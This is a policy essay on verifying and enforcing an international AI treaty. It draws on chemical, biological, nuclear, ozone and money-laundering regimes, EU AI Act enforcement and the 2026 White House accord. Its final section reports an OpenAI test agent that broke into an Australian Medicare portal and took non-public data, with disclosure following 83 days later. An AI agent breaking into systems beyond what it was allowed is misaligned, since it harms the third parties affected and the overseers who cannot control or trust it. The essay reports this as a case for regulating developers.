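The tools are at very different stages. Governments could begin registering and visiting large data centres almost immediately, because this needs inspectors and legal authority more than new inventions. Location checks have advanced since 2024, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms are not ready for use, especially those that require changes to the chips. Engineers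 have yet to build many of the proposed security features and monitoring devices, or test them against a state trying to defeat them. In autumn 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, still urged the US government to speed up the development of verification technology so that governments that distrust each other could make agreements.

Martin and Kelly (2026) are more confident. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they say that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is credible for the size and location of big data centres, but less so for many of the safety measures that a treaty might require. Satellite images and chip counts can't show whether a developer tested a model properly or kept its weights secure. For now, that evidence would come from the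 company's own records, its employees and auditors with access to the model. The national institutes in the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues could supply such auditors, but other governments would want their own experts, or neutral ones, to take part.

Timing is the other difficulty. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) combines the available methods in a scenario that begins after a "warning shot", a serious incident that frightens both governments into acting. That is a realistic guess about politics, but governments that had prepared nothing would have to negotiate an agreement while still designing the equipment to check it. In 2023, Mauricio Baker recommended building an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to fill its gaps quickly once the political will exists. A small register of the largest data centres, with a few visits a year,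 would be such a system.

### Inspection and secrecy

An inspector in an AI data centre might learn how a company trains its models, who its customers are and what work it does for the armed forces. In the worst case, the inspector could help steal the models' weights. These fears have some basis. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. Those companies would be unlikely to welcome inspectors from China.

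The CWC addresses this problem through managed access, a set of rules that let the host protect its secrets during a challenge inspection. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present. It can also restrict inspectors to rooms chosen at random. But a host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern by other means.

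Some managed-access methods used at chemical plants would transfer easily to AI. Inspectors could count chips and read serial numbers with every screen switched off, and randomly select which halls to enter. But a chemical plant can log off its computers without hiding the chemicals, whereas in a data centre the computers are what inspectors need to check. Managed access would therefore let them verify how much computing power a site has, but would reveal little about how it is used.

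Scientists working on warhead verification have developed "information barriers", instruments that measure a secret object but show the inspector only whether it passes. The British and Norwegian governments built and tested one together from 2007. An AI equivalent would examine a chip's records inside the data centre and report only whether the training run had exceeded the limit. The host would need to be sure that the device could not leak anything else, and the inspectors would need to be sure that the host could not rig it, so the two would probably have to build it jointly. Nobody has yet shown that such a device would work at the scale of a frontier data centre.

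For now, the parties have to give up some secrecy in return for some assurance of compliance. Wasil and colleagues expect states to accept more openness when they perceive more danger. On that view, moderately worried governments might agree to declare their largest data centres and allow the chips to be counted, but only very worried ones would give a foreign monitoring device access to the records of a military training run.

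## Enforcement against states

In the inequality G < p × L, p is the probability that other states detect a breach multiplied by the probability that they then agree to punish it. Against a powerful state, agreement to punish is usually harder to get than evidence. Suppose inspectors would detect 80 per cent of breaches, but governments would punish only 10 per cent of those detected. Then p is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent, and deterring a breach worth $1 billion takes a penalty above $12.5 billion. Perfect detection would lower that threshold only to $10 billion, while punishing half of detected breaches would lower it to $2.5 billion, even with detection still at 80 per cent.

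### From publicity to force

The table lists the main sanctions on states from weakest to strongest, but the order is approximate because a trade embargo often hurts a state more than losing a court case.

| Sanction | Who decides | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | a treaty body or any government | the narcotics board can call public attention to a country | some governments do not mind |
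| Loss of voting rights | usually the conference of parties | Syria in the OPCW, 2021 | costs the state little |
| Suspension of benefits | the treaty's governing body | the IAEA can cut off technical help | useless against a state that needs no help |
| Trade measures | a treaty body or individual governments | the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with outsiders | suppliers have to cooperate, and lose sales |
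| Court ruling or arbitration | judges | disputes under the drug conventions | the loser can ignore it |
| Referral to the Security Council | a treaty body or a single party | North Korea and Iran | five states have a veto |
| Force | the Security Council, or states acting alone | strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, 2025 | may start a war |

Llerena rates each treaty yes or no on enforcement, and several of his yes ratings rest on weak clauses. For the 1988 drug convention, he cites Article 32, which allows disputes to go to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. But the article also lets a state opt out when it joins, and both the United States and China did. Llerena himself notes that parties to the Basel Convention may refuse to go to court or arbitration.

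The "yes" rating for CITES on enforcement against states is correct because its Standing Committee can recommend that all parties stop trading in wildlife with a country that breaks the rules, and it has done this to dozens of countries. The arbitration clause that Llerena cites does not justify the rating.

Llerena's "no" for the NPT is harder to defend. The IAEA's board can report a violator to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply. The agency can also withdraw its assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment. Llerena does not count a complaint to the Council as enforcement because a sanction may not follow, but ICJ judgments have the same defect. If the losing state disobeys, the winner's remedy under the UN Charter is to ask the Security Council for help. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with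 a judgment in Nicaragua's favour.

It would be more useful to ask whether a sanction can take effect without the accused state's consent, and whether anyone has ever used it. The CWC, CITES and the Montreal Protocol meet both criteria. The NPT meets them only when no permanent member of the UN Security Council protects the accused state. The BWC does not meet them, and the Cartagena Protocol's rating would probably change from yes to no because its court and arbitration procedures are optional.

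Llerena's advice to drafters is better than his scoring. He recommends that one party to a dispute be able to start a binding procedure without the other's consent, that the judges or arbitrators understand the science, and that the process begin with less adversarial steps.

### Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article XII of the CWC sets out a sequence of sanctions. The Executive Council asks a state to correct a problem by a deadline. If the state fails, the conference of all parties can restrict or suspend its rights. If a banned activity could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the conference can recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions, but each party decides whether to take them. The conference must bring particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. It cannot expel a state, as Syria Direct explains.

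Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes, which the United States prepared after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. The Security Council endorsed the plan on 27 September in Resolution 2118, and the convention entered into force for Syria on 14 October, according to *OPCW reinstates Syria’s rights under Chemical Weapons Convention* by TASS, the Russian state news agency. TASS credits Russia's intervention with resolving the crisis, but the threat of American strikes surely helped.

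Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals but kept others. It declared 26 locations, and the OPCW came to suspect about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). By 2021, the US government had counted at least 50 more uses of chemical weapons since Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, HSToday reports.

In Resolution 2118, the Security Council had warned of measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force, but imposing them required another vote. On 28 February 2017, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution to impose such measures, which nine of the 15 members supported. In October and November, Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the work of a joint UN and OPCW team that had blamed Syria for several attacks, and the team had to disband. The United States attacked a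 Syrian air base in April 2017 and, with Britain and France, struck three more sites a year later, both times without the Council's authorization.

In June 2018 the OPCW's members got around the veto by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself name those responsible for attacks. Its investigators concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. That July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and related facilities, according to FDD (2021), an American think tank that favours tough measures against Syria. Syria completed none of the three required measures, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group.

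On 21 April 2021 the OPCW conference suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, above the required two-thirds, according to DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) notes that the OPCW had never before suspended a member's rights. Russia, China and Iran voted against, according to Naharnet's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Votes to Suspend Syria's Rights* (2021). Russia could not block the decision, but later complained in the Security Council that it broke both the convention and a long practice of consensus, according to United Nations records.

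The penalty did little harm to Syria. It came nine months after the deadline was set and four years after the attacks on Ltamenah, and it did not reduce the country's trade or funds. President Bashar al-Assad made no concessions in response. Syria changed course only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors in.

The OPCW restored Syria's rights after loosening the condition it had first set. Under the 2021 decision, the rights would return only when the organisation's head reported that Syria had completed every measure. In November 2025 the conference instead let the Executive Council restore them in light of "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). In May 2026 the organisation announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs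 and rockets. On 9 July the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, although some of these weapons had not yet been destroyed. Qatar drafted the decision, and 66 other states sponsored it.

The suspension did give the new government something to gain by cooperating. An AI treaty should define from the start how a state can get a sanction lifted. If that requires perfect compliance, a government that inherits its predecessor's violations has less reason to reveal them.

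### The biological weapons complaint of 2022

The strongest step the BWC offers is a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. The complaint must include all the evidence the accusing party has, and every party must cooperate with any investigation the Council begins.

So far only Russia has made such a complaint, over its allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. It first called a consultative meeting of the parties, which ended on 9 September 2022 without agreement. On 24 October it complained to the Security Council and proposed that a commission of all 15 Council members investigate and report by the end of November. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

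Few governments believed the Russian allegation, so the result was reasonable. But the procedure could not show that the allegation was false, because no inspector went to Ukraine. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes, including votes on investigations. This rule should stop a permanent member from vetoing an investigation of itself, but the permanent members seldom follow it.

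Llerena would let his AI commission or the treaty's secretariat explain technical complaints to the Security Council and select those that deserve its attention. That would help ambassadors who know little about training runs, but a permanent member could still veto action.

### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea escaped the NPT by withdrawing, which the treaty allows if a party decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave the required three months' notice on 12 March 1993, after the IAEA had demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider its withdrawal. North Korea suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. The following year it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange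 for fuel oil and two power reactors.

That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day, on the grounds that it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council again in February. The Council discussed the case in April but took no action.

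The UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and three years and nine months after its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council tightened the sanctions repeatedly, but North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

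The sanctions at least established that the Security Council can still act against a state that has left a treaty, because the Council's powers come from the UN Charter. But the sanctions came too late, and China, North Korea's main trading partner, did not want its neighbour to collapse.

Sanctions achieved more against Iran, which stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was still complying. Iran then began to exceed the limits. Sanctions work partly through the promise to lift them in return for compliance, and the US withdrawal made that promise much less credible.

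The Iran deal also prevented permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to block the return of UN sanctions. If a participant reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so vetoing that vote would bring them back. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. The parties to an AI treaty could ask the Council to approve penalties in advance on the same terms. The United States and China would then have to vote for a procedure that others could use against them, whereas the one they approved for Iran could be used only against Iran.

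### Trade limits and money in the ozone regime

The Montreal Protocol uses trade restrictions to put pressure on states that have not joined, even though they have broken no rule. It required its parties to stop importing the main ozone-destroying gases from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. A non-party was exempt only if it met the same standards as the parties and reported its data. Each country that joined left the remaining non-parties with a smaller market, so they lost more trade by staying out.

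These limits alone would have been harsh on poorer countries, which had done little of the damage. So the parties gave them an extra ten years to comply and in 1990 agreed on a fund to pay the additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member now belongs to the Protocol.

When a party does not meet its obligations, a committee of ten parties examines the case. The secretariat, another party or the state itself can start the process. The annual meeting can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend the state's rights under the Protocol, including its trading rights.

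In 1995 Russia said that it could not meet the Montreal Protocol's 1996 deadline for ending production of ozone-depleting gases. The other parties largely limited its exports of the gases to former Soviet countries and tied financial help to its progress. Russia protested, but used foreign money to close its last plants at the end of 2000. The parties were able to sanction a permanent member of the Security Council because the decision did not go through the Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia also needed the money and had little strategic interest in refrigerants, which made enforcement easier.

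The AI equivalent would be to restrict non-members' access to chips, cloud computing and markets. This might work very well against a medium-sized country. It would work against the United States or China only if the other had joined the treaty and the rest of the world were willing to accept the consequences of a confrontation.

### An undeclared training run

Suppose State A, a leader in AI with a permanent seat on the Security Council, has accepted a limit on training compute. It secretly begins a 90-day training run that exceeds the limit. On day 60, State B learns of the run from an engineer and satellite images.

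Under the CWC's rules, State B could demand a challenge inspection immediately. State A would have to let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival, and they could stay for 84 hours. They might report their first findings around day 75, while the run was still going. But State A could use managed access to hide what its computers were doing. Even if the evidence were clear, the Executive Council would have to set a deadline for correction. If it allowed 90 days, as it did for Syria, the conference could not suspend State A's rights before day 165, which would be 75 days after the model was finished. Any harsher measure would depend on individual governments or on the Security Council, where State A has a veto.

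Under the BWC's rules, there would be no inspectors. State B could ask for consultations, which took more than two months in Russia's case, or complain directly to the Security Council, where State A would veto an investigation.

The NPT's procedure might never begin, because the treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections. If an AI treaty exempted its leading states in the same way, State A would not have to open its data centres to inspectors. Without that exemption, State A would face something like the procedure used on Iran, where three and a half years passed between the exposure of the secret programme and the IAEA's report to the Security Council. State A could also give notice of withdrawal on day 60 and leave the treaty by day 150.

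*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sets out a much faster process. A state would have to acknowledge another state's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A simple majority of a 15-member council could then order an inspection, and the state would have 24 hours to open the site. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats on this council but no veto. If the council found a violation, it could order the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

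| Procedure | Earliest inspection | Earliest formal penalty | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | about day 66 | about day 165, loss of votes | State A's veto |
| BWC | none | none | State A's veto, on the first vote |
| NPT | none, if State A has a nuclear power's privileges | none | before it begins, or at a veto or withdrawal |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | about day 67 | about day 75, an order to give up chips | State A's refusal to obey |

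Under the draft, both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. The agency is supposed to maintain lists of approved people, but a state that planned to cheat could reject most of the names in advance.

Removing the veto would not make State A comply. A state that leads in AI can usually retaliate against states that punish it, since their companies may depend on its chips or cloud services. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which chip and arms makers need, and suspended them within weeks as part of a trade truce with the United States. Few governments would risk that kind of retaliation over one training run that nobody had proved dangerous.

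One response to the problem of speed is to settle the consequences before a dispute arises. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that governments agree on early warning signs, such as sharp progress towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities, or a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself. If these signs showed that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards, specified steps in development would slow or pause. A state could still cheat, but governments would not have to negotiate its obligations after the warning signs appeared.

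### Denying chips

Baker suggests denying chips to states that violate the treaty or stay outside it. This does not require a court and, unlike most penalties, it also makes a violator less able to commit another breach.

Denying chips to a state that already has many would take effect slowly. A country with 100,000 H100-class chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, enough for three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, without importing anything. Denial would hurt it only as those chips wore out or fell behind newer ones.

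The larger objection is that denial depends on a handful of suppliers. The governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States would largely decide whether a penalty took effect, and the United States is very unlikely to withhold Nvidia's chips from itself. Each denial would give China another reason to build its own supply, which would make later denials less effective. Taiwan's role also creates a legal difficulty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. The draft treaty suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections, under which the IAEA inspects Taiwanese facilities through an agreement that also involves the United States.

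The draft also describes a technical remedy in which new chips would have locks that need regular approval from several parties. Other states could then disable the chips of a violator or of a country that withdrew. This would make denial immediate and expose the United States and China to it equally. It would also let each cripple the other's economy in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan. Until engineers can build a lock that can be used only for its agreed purpose, chip denial is a serious threat mainly to states that neither make advanced chips nor have a friendly supplier.

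### Sharing benefits with members

A treaty can also encourage states to remain members and comply by offering them benefits. The NPT promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons, and Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW similarly supports peaceful chemistry. Baker suggests that parties to an AI treaty could receive access to the most advanced systems for public services and development, with help in using them, as long as they kept to the restrictions. A government that relied on such a system in its hospitals would have more to lose by cheating.

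India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Sharing a powerful AI model could similarly spread the abilities that the treaty was meant to contain. The parties could reduce this risk by offering access over the internet without sharing the weights, which would also make access easy to withdraw.

Unequal treatment is a harder problem. India never joined the NPT, which it considers discriminatory because it lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. Many governments would say the same of an AI treaty that let American and Chinese companies own the best models while everyone else rented them. Some would prefer a slightly worse open-weight model that was free and that nobody could switch off. A fund for computing power and training in poorer countries would answer part of the complaint, since those countries would gain some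 capacity of their own. But no offer of access would restrain the United States and China, which already have the models.

A small group of states could start before others join. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union made an agreement on chemical weapons in 1990 and pledged to work towards a global ban, which followed in 1993. He recommends that an agreement among a few AI states be open to others from the start, because countries exposed to the same risks would not see a closed agreement as legitimate.

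### Listing states that fall short

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, enforces its standards without a treaty. Its members evaluate one another's laws and practices. FATF then publishes a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and a "black list" of those that present the greatest risk. In late 2025 the black list contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Banks check customers from listed countries more closely, which makes doing business there slower and more expensive. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being on the grey list reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

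An AI version of the FATF list could name states that failed to supervise their developers, and chip sellers, cloud companies and insurers would then examine customers in those states more carefully. Listing a state would not require a Security Council vote, and the state could get off the list by correcting the failure. This also fits the aim of Wagman, who once chaired FATF's Risk Group, to make cheating detectable and costly enough that states comply without trusting each other.

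FATF has been much gentler with powerful countries. The 2016 evaluation of the United States gave the lowest mark to US rules on identifying companies' true owners, yet FATF never listed the country. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but had not put it on either list by the end of 2025, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Because FATF decides by consensus, a large country's allies can easily protect it.

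An AI agency could publish a score for every state and automatically list those below a fixed mark, unless most members voted otherwise. This would be fairer and would make the first evaluations of the United States and China a real test, but it would also make both countries less willing to take part. Listing also works only if companies can avoid the listed country, which is hard when it makes the chips or models they use.

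### Arbitration

Arbitrators could settle questions that diplomats would argue about for years, such as whether two linked training runs count as a single run. A reasoned decision from neutral experts would make it harder for a government to dismiss an accusation as propaganda, and would protect states against false accusations.

Both leading AI states have refused to comply with international rulings. The United States rejected the ICJ's judgment in the Nicaragua case. China refused to take part in a case over its claims in the South China Sea, and when the tribunal ruled against it in 2016, China called the award void. That case took three and a half years, far longer than any training run.

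Courts can move faster in urgent cases. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine 18 days after Ukraine brought its case, but Russia ignored the order. Arbitration would therefore be most useful in disputes that both sides wanted to settle, and as a check on other sanctions. A state that had lost its chip supply could ask a tribunal whether the evidence justified the penalty. The option of such a review might make more governments willing to accept chip denial.

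### Protective Actions

Article XII of the draft superintelligence treaty would let any party use force to stop the development of a superintelligent AI, which the draft defines as one able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. These "Protective Actions" include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, and may target states outside the treaty. The acting state needs credible evidence and must normally try milder measures first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The treaty's council reviews the action afterwards, and other parties promise not to retaliate.

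If one completed project could kill everyone, as the draft assumes, the case for authorising force is strong. A fine or lost vote would be too small a penalty for the breach, and any penalty imposed afterwards would be worthless. States also use force whether or not a treaty permits it, as Israel and the United States did against Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. According to the draft's annotations, clear rules would strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely.

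A state under attack may not keep its promise to show restraint. The two leading AI states have nuclear weapons, and neither could be sure that a strike on its data centres was not the start of a wider war. The attacking state would also be the first to judge its own evidence. Its judgement could be badly wrong, as American claims about Iraq's weapons were in 2003, and a review after the strike would not undo the damage.

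The legal basis is doubtful too. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies if an armed attack occurs. The Charter prevails over other treaties, and a treaty cannot bind states that have not joined it. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building a nuclear weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

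Force can also damage verification. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes of June 2025. The draft would require states to gather their AI chips in declared facilities, which, according to its annotations, would make the chips easier to destroy. A government that thought it might be attacked would have a good reason not to declare some of its sites.

The drafters could require a majority vote of the council before any strike, except when a dangerous run was about to finish. They could also limit the first response to cutting a site's power or network. Both changes would reduce the risk of abuse but slow the response. Protective Actions would then be most plausible against an illegal data centre in a small state whose government could not or would not close it. A Protective Action against the United States or China would still be an attack on a nuclear power.

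The same threat is supposed to deter withdrawal. A state that left would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, remove or disable its larger groups of AI chips. A government that left to build a superintelligent AI would be very unlikely to give up its chips, and would spend the year preparing to withstand an attack. The annotations mention less violent safeguards, such as placing important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner withdrew. This would reduce the United States' and China's control over their own infrastructure, but it would leave a state that withdrew with fewer chips.

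The most credible penalty between the two leading states is reciprocity, meaning that if one breaks the limit, the other stops observing it. International law already allows a party to suspend a treaty after a serious breach by another, and the United States cited Russian violations when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. The threat deters a government that values its rival's restraint, and carrying it out requires no vote. A treaty could keep the response proportionate, for example by allowing one matching training run for each illegal one. But every other country would then face two dangerous models instead of one.

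## Enforcement against companies and individuals

A treaty binds states, but companies build frontier AI. If OpenAI skipped a safety test that a treaty required, only the United States could be in breach, and only if it had failed to make its developers run the test. Treaty bodies can rarely fine a company or arrest an engineer, so they depend on national regulators, prosecutors and courts.

### The duty to legislate

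Treaties usually reach companies and individuals by obliging each party to pass national laws. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each party to criminalise the banned activities, including when its citizens carry them out abroad. Each party must also help other parties' prosecutors and name a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

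Japan saw the need for such laws in March 1995, when the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway. It had no law that specifically banned making sarin, and passed one the following month. National laws can also be applied too broadly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction under the American chemical weapons law of a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's car, mailbox and door handle. The court held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover such a local crime.

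Many parties have only partly carried out the duty. According to OPCW figures from the early 2020s, nearly all 193 parties had named a national authority, but only about 120 had laws covering all the basic measures that the organisation checks. The others had partial laws or none. Many of these countries have little chemical industry, so the gaps may do limited harm. But a country with no AI developers and no law could attract an AI company that wanted to avoid the rules.

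The drug conventions are more detailed about crimes. The 1988 convention lists acts that each party must punish, from manufacture to money laundering, with penalties such as prison, fines and confiscation. A party must be able to try crimes committed on its territory or its ships, and may also try crimes by its citizens elsewhere. Parties must treat the listed crimes as grounds for extradition, and a party that refuses to extradite a suspect because he is its citizen must normally refer the case to its own prosecutors. But these crimes require intent, and unlike a smuggler, who usually knows what he is carrying, an AI company may honestly not know what its agent is about to do.

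Civil liability can apply without proof of intent. The Nagoya-Kuala Lumpur protocol of 2010, in force since 2018, supplements the Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms. If a modified organism that has crossed a border damages biodiversity, the operator (whoever controls the organism) must tell the authorities, assess the damage and take reasonable steps to repair it. The authorities can also do this themselves and charge the operator. For compensation claims, however, each party to the protocol may apply its existing law, and compulsory insurance is optional. An AI treaty could copy the duty to respond, but it would need firmer rules on compensation.

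### The EU's power to fine

The European Union already enforces rules on developers, including American ones. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

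The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside testing, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not fined a model provider by the end of that month.

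Even the maximum fine may be too small to deter a leading developer. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, it would be €1.2 billion. If the company expected a one-in-four chance of paying it, the expected penalty would be €300 million, well below the cost of the chips for a large training run. A laboratory with billions from investors but no sales would risk only €15 million. Closing the market is therefore the stronger threat, at least for companies that sell in Europe. The Act applies to models that a provider places on the EU market, so the Commission has less power over a model that a company uses only internally.

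Using either power carries a political risk. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of retaliation. Researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use its new powers early. One of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

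### The White House accord, clause by clause

The accord that President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed on 29 September is not backed by comparable powers. The table uses the accord's text as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

| Clause | What an outsider could check | What anyone could enforce |
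|---|---|---|
| "Robust" internal controls that monitor models and stop them hacking other systems | whether known incidents continue | very little, since "robust" has no measure |
| An internal team that checks the controls | whether the team exists | nothing, since the company decides what the team can do |
| Assessment by an independent auditor | whether there is an auditor, and perhaps who | the audit contract, but only by the company and the auditor |
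| An independent board committee that oversees the work | who its members are | shareholders might sue directors who ignored clear warnings |
| Regular meetings on standards and best practices | whether the companies meet | nothing, since the clause requires no result |
| A remark that future laws "may make sense" | whether Congress passes one | nothing until then |

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investments examines the accord's wording. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord states that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers of control. The negotiator notes that government lawyers would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has breached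 them. The accord uses "will" only in the promise to meet. A later sentence says that the companies "are committed to doing this", which is firmer but sets no deadline or penalty.

The accord also specifies no common auditor or testing method for audits, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests.

American consumer law could make some of the promises weakly enforceable. It bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has often acted against companies that broke their published privacy promises. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might face a similar case, though one whose controls merely worked badly probably would not. The accord would be more useful as a first draft of a law, since Congress could replace "should" with "shall", set a date and a common standard, and give a regulator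 the right to see the audits.

### Training abroad and published weights

Suppose a company based in a treaty state sets up a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty and trains its next model there. The CWC's rule on citizens abroad would not be enough, because it doesn't cover companies. An AI treaty would have to require each party to regulate every developer that its companies or citizens control, wherever the training takes place. Inspectors still could not enter the foreign data centre, but a regulator could demand the records from the parent company and punish it for refusing.

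That would fail if the whole company moved. Shipping has long had this problem, because owners can register their vessels in countries with lax rules. Port authorities therefore inspect foreign ships on arrival and detain unsafe ones, and European ports have coordinated these inspections since 1982. Members of an AI treaty could similarly control access to their markets. A developer could train its models anywhere, but it would have to show how it had trained and tested them before selling to customers in member states.

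Enforcement is harder once a model's weights are published, because no penalty can recall them. A court can fine the publisher, and regulators can order hosting sites to remove the files and cloud companies not to run them. These steps would hinder casual users but not a determined group with its own chips. A publisher sued for damages could also argue that the harm was caused by whoever retrained the model for harmful use.

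A regulator could require publishers to obtain a licence before publishing a model in the strictest tier, and to prove that they could pay for the damage their own tests gave them reason to expect. An employee who leaked the weights of such a model could face criminal charges. None of these measures would stop a publisher in a country outside the treaty.

### An agent that broke into an Australian portal

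The third difficulty is harm that crosses a border, as in the well-documented breach of an Australian health data portal. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of a test. It had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency when it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to emails summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

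OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the following afternoon, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, earlier that month, about a week before the company formally told the government.

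The government waited 83 days for a warning because OpenAI took about 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to disclose it. Australian law already gives firms 72 hours to disclose certain intrusions, and TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that new rules for AI companies may follow the same model. A 72-hour limit starting on 12 August, when OpenAI found the breach, would have required a warning by 15 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, so developers also need a duty to monitor their agents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

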